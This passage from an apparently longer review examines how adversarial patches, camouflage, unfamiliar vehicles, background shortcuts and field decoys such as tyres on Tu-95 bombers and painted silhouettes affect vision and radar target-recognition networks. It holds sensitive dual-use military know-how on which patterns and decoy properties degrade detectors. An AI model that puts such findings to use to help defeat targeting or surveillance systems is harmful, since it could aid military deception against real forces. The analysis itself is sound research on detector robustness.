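| Car park | Grey | Roof | 51% |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | 21% |
| Car park | White | Roof | 75% |

The ranges cover sun, shade and moving cars. The frames come from continuous video, so neighbouring ones are almost identical. The trial therefore amounts to 11 combinations of car, patch and conditions rather than thousands of independent views.

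The patches, which were designed to hide cars, lowered the detector's scores but left it uncertain rather than confidently wrong. In one example, a patch on the ground lowered a car's objectness from 0.914 to 0.288, or from 2.4 to −0.9 in log-odds. Two cars with roof patches went from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses all three cars. With a threshold of 0.25, it would still detect them but would produce more false alarms elsewhere. The trial did not test whether a patch can produce a wrong class with near-certainty.

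Covering the roof with any pattern may account for part of the effect. On screen, random patterns on the roof lowered objectness by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for computed patterns. Du and colleagues printed only computed patterns, so the outdoor tests have no random-pattern control. In the outdoor car park test, the white car's objectness fell by 25%, less than the 51% drop from random patterns on screen.

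In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the importance of the computed pattern depends on the measure. Computed roof patches lowered mAP from 56% to 6%, and random ones lowered it to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed pattern, but random patches alone produced a 36-point drop, compared with 50 points for computed ones. Objectness fell by 73% with computed patches and 29% with random ones, so the computed pattern mattered more by that measure. The outdoor figures in their paper come from Du and colleagues, whom they cite, and are not a second trial.

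Patches around the car did better than roof patches on screen but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch stays aligned with the car as it moves, whereas a change in viewpoint or a small error in placement alters how a pattern on the ground lines up with the car. This fits the idea that patterns relying on fragile spatial relationships lose their effect outdoors, while strong local patterns keep theirs. The linearity and feature-based accounts both predict that a strong local pattern can outweigh the rest of the image, so the result does not favour either.

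*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a shorter trial that controlled better for the effect of covering part of the person. Researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car. The detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 when the pedestrian held a blank sheet of A4 paper, but they did not detect the pedestrian at all when a sheet of the same size had a pattern printed on it, so the sheet's presence cannot explain the failure. The detectors again missed the object instead of mislabeling it, so there was no wrong label whose confidence the researchers could record.

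### Camouflage on models, screens and real vehicles

Covering a whole car is expensive, so researchers often test painted patterns on scale models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used an 18 cm 3D-printed car. The researchers projected real photographs onto a whiteboard, placed the car in the scene and photographed it with a phone. One set of photographs showed vehicles from overhead. The detector missed the camouflaged car in every physical test image. The researchers considered the images too few for a reliable precision figure and claim only that patterns learned in simulation could work on real objects.

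*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tests camouflage in a driving simulator and on 1:24 scale models. The simulated car appears from 1,440 viewing angles, covering eight heights and 180 directions. Such tests cover angles far more thoroughly than a trial with three cars on a street. But a model a few centimetres high does not reproduce haze, dirt, reflections from full-sized panels or the loss of detail over hundreds of metres.

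Camouflage tests on scale models also provide incidental evidence about decoys. Such a test makes sense only if the detector classifies the model without camouflage as a car. A detector that does so has already misclassified a mock-up as a real vehicle, although in a scene arranged to make its size look right.

Other camouflage studies are purely digital. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to colours closer to those of real military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that they hide physical objects. Printing, colour accuracy and the folding of cloth would need separate tests.

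Ordinary camouflage, which is not optimised against a network, can also cause many errors. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) collected 303 real photographs of seven types of military vehicle under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to work against several kinds of sensor. They used GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects named in text, after training it further on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles.

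| Test photographs | mAP |
|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged | 86.6 |
| All camouflaged | 56.8 |
| Foliage | 54.1 |
| Netting | 60.4 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 |

The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, where people can easily see the vehicle. Stein and colleagues conclude that the detector had more trouble telling similar vehicles apart than finding them. Some of its errors were therefore probably wrong labels, which makes this trial more relevant to mislabeling than the patch trials are. But the results are in mAP, which does not show how confident the detector was in those labels.

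Stein and colleagues point out that branches and netting break up a vehicle's outline, while multi-spectral camouflage mostly changes its surface and leaves the outline intact. The smaller drop for multi-spectral camouflage suggests that outline mattered more to this detector than surface texture, but the comparison is imperfect because the multi-spectral photographs cover only four of the seven vehicle types. If outline does matter more, a decoy with the right outline and an unconvincing surface could still score well, as the cold inflatable did with the invented tank classifier.

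Stein and colleagues also tested a remedy in the trial. Using an image generator to add camouflage to a quarter of the training images raised mAP on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. Drawing black bars over the images instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from learning to handle hidden parts and part from seeing realistic camouflage. Neither method noticeably changed performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. The results fit the prediction that more varied training helps the network find features that remain informative when others disappear.

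### Thermal images of vehicles absent from training

Real vehicles that were not in a network's training data provide indirect evidence about decoys. They share wheels, tracks and turrets with the vehicles in that data but are not designed to copy any one of them. A good decoy imitates a specific vehicle, so it should be harder to reject.

Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, tested softmax confidence on visible and thermal images of eight civilian and military vehicle types. They trained a ResNet-18 on five randomly chosen types, then gave it images of all eight. The table shows how often softmax confidence was higher for the known vehicle in a random pair of one known and one unknown vehicle.

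| Distance | Visible images | Thermal images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 96% | 94% |
| 2 km | 89% | 95% |
| 3 km | 90% | 86% |

Confidence was a useful warning sign, especially at close range. Results for thermal images at 3 km varied by about seven points between runs, so the exact effect of distance is uncertain. A decline with distance would make sense, because a distant vehicle fills fewer pixels and shows less distinguishing detail.

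Safaei and colleagues say that ordinary classifiers classify unknown vehicles with high confidence, but their paper reports rankings and accuracy, not the confidence of individual wrong answers.

They also added a separate yes-or-no output for each known type. The softmax chooses the nearest type, and that type's own output then accepts or rejects the choice. For thermal images from all distances combined, the share of correct answers, including "unknown", rose from 78% to 86%. This supports the claim that the softmax's forced choice contributes to the problem, but 14% of answers were still wrong, so removing the forced choice is not enough.

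### Radar images of unfamiliar vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that a moving antenna records, so it works at night and through cloud. Since the 1990s, researchers have used MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Networks now classify about 99% of its standard test images correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger collection, warns that results on MSTAR cannot show that the recognition problem is solved, because MSTAR was recorded under ideal conditions.

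Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a small convolutional network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and tested it on 3,502 images of all ten. When the known types were a howitzer and four armoured vehicles, softmax confidence separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well. When they swapped the known and unknown types, the two groups' confidence values overlapped much more. On this dataset, how well confidence identifies unknown vehicles therefore depends on which types are left out of training. Lee and Kim show the confidence values only as plots and give no average for the wrong answers.

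The amount of training data mattered too. With 1,784 training images, a score that Lee and Kim computed from the last hidden layer ranked 92% of known and unknown pairs correctly. With 90 images, it ranked 53% correctly, barely better than guessing. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) reports a related pattern for networks trained to recognise seven MSTAR types. More examples of each known type made the three held-out types easier to recognise as unknown, but made little difference for less similar inputs. For networks also trained on example outliers, the held-out vehicles remained the hardest inputs to flag. Both results fit the idea that a network can reject clutter using coarse features but needs specific ones to reject inputs that closely resemble the known types.

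Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, looked at the activations instead of the softmax. They trained ResNet-20 networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types with heavy added noise. They flagged a new image as unfamiliar if its last-layer activations pointed in a different direction from those of every training image. In the four networks they examined closely, this method flagged:

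- all 7,200 photographs of small household objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise
- 82% to 96% of 114 radar images of two familiar vehicles from a steeper angle
- 48% to 92% of simulated images without the added noise
- 16% to 32% of real radar images from familiar angles

The first result confirms the prediction that unrelated clutter produces unusual combinations of features. The method ignores the length of the activation vector, so it identified the clutter from direction alone. The networks classified most of the noise-free simulated images correctly, but the method flagged many of them. The network with the most flags on the steep-angle images also had the highest accuracy on them. Rainey and colleagues concluded that such flags cannot replace a measure of accuracy. The method might also miss a good decoy if the decoy does not look unusual.

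### When the background supplies the answer

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, removed the vehicles from MSTAR by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image to zero, then trained a ConvNeXt network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide frames of ground. The network classified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A similar test on ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 civilian vehicle types, gave 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

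Within one image collection, the ground around a vehicle predicts its type, so ordinary training rewards a network for using it. Such a network could identify a vehicle where there is only a decoy or empty ground. When Shaya tested networks on scenes absent from training, accuracy was 30.8% when they were given only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings, but 22.8% when they were given the whole image. A decoy's score may therefore depend on its location as well as its appearance, and a result from one test site may not hold at another.

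Shaya also studied missing viewing angles, a common gap in real reference libraries. The network trained on images of all 40 vehicle types, but for ten of them it had none from the angle used in the test images. He varied which ten types lacked that angle so that each type took a turn.

| Gap between training and test angle | Accuracy if no type has images from the test angle | Accuracy on missing types if the others do | Missing types labelled as one of the others |
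|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding images of other vehicles made the network worse at recognising the missing ones. At a gap of 45°, 98% of its errors were choices of a type it had seen from the test angle, compared with the 77% expected if errors were spread evenly over the wrong types. Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the look of a steep angle as evidence for the types it had seen from there. Such a feature is useful in training but misleading outside it, even with no attacker or decoy involved.

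Shaya calls these errors confident identifications of the wrong vehicle but gives no softmax values. The figures show that the network nearly always chose a familiar-looking answer, but its confidence could have been 40% or 99%. ConvNeXt also uses smooth units rather than ReLU, so the result does not depend on exact piecewise linearity.

### Tyres on bombers

Satellite photographs from August 2023 show car tyres on the wings and fuselage of Russian Tu-95 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. According to DroneXL (2024), which cites The Barents Observer, later images showed up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at the Olenya air base in the Arctic. The photographs show where the tyres were, but not what they were for or whether they worked.

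The most direct official comment came in September 2024 from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes her as saying that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called it a classic unclassified example while arguing that users should be able to retrain models quickly. She did not identify a model or test, or give an error rate.

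The article's headline presents her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her words support only the narrower claim that tyres can make aircraft harder for vision models to recognise. They do not establish that tyres caused any particular weapon to miss a bomber.

The weapons in question may not have used neural networks either. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that compare their sensor image with a stored one, which can be done without a trained network. Others suggested that the tyres gave some physical protection against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* similarly suggests that dark paint on Russian warships could hide their outline from a missile's infrared sensor, but presents this only as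 the idea behind the paint.

If a neural network did examine the bombers, the accounts based on learned features would predict a lower score for "aircraft" and so a missed detection, because the tyres hide parts of the wings and add shapes that aircraft in the training images probably lacked. This could happen without anyone using a network's gradient to choose where to put the tyres. The closest experimental evidence is that random roof patterns and ordinary netting, which also hide familiar features, impair detection.

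Moore also said that users would likely respond by labelling pictures of aircraft with tyres and retraining the model, but if that takes six months, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. The experiment by Stein and colleagues suggests that retraining would only partly help, since their best training set recovered 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage.

### Decoys in the field

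Russia has also painted silhouettes of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. These are decoys in the strict sense because they imitate aircraft instead of hiding them. From directly overhead, a silhouette has the outline of an aircraft but not its height, and its paint may warm and cool differently from an aircraft's surface. A network that relies heavily on outlines should give the silhouette a high aircraft score in visible-light images. The War Zone infers that Russia painted the silhouettes to confuse imaging sensors, but reports no test of a network on them.

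The same limit applies to the inflatable tanks that Militarnyi described and the foam and wooden drones in Maurin's account. The reports show that such decoys exist and describe what they imitate. Even a confirmed strike on a decoy would not show that a neural network had misclassified it, because a human operator could have selected the target, or it could have been selected using radar or stored coordinates. Determining the network's role would require the image it received, its prediction and preferably its logits.

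General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that one cannot just put up an inflatable F-35 and expect everyone to believe in it. He argued that to fool advanced algorithms, a decoy must also imitate an aircraft's signature and pattern of activity. His remark is a judgement rather than a test result, but it is consistent with the invented two-sensor example, in which only a separate rule about heat could reject the inflatable.
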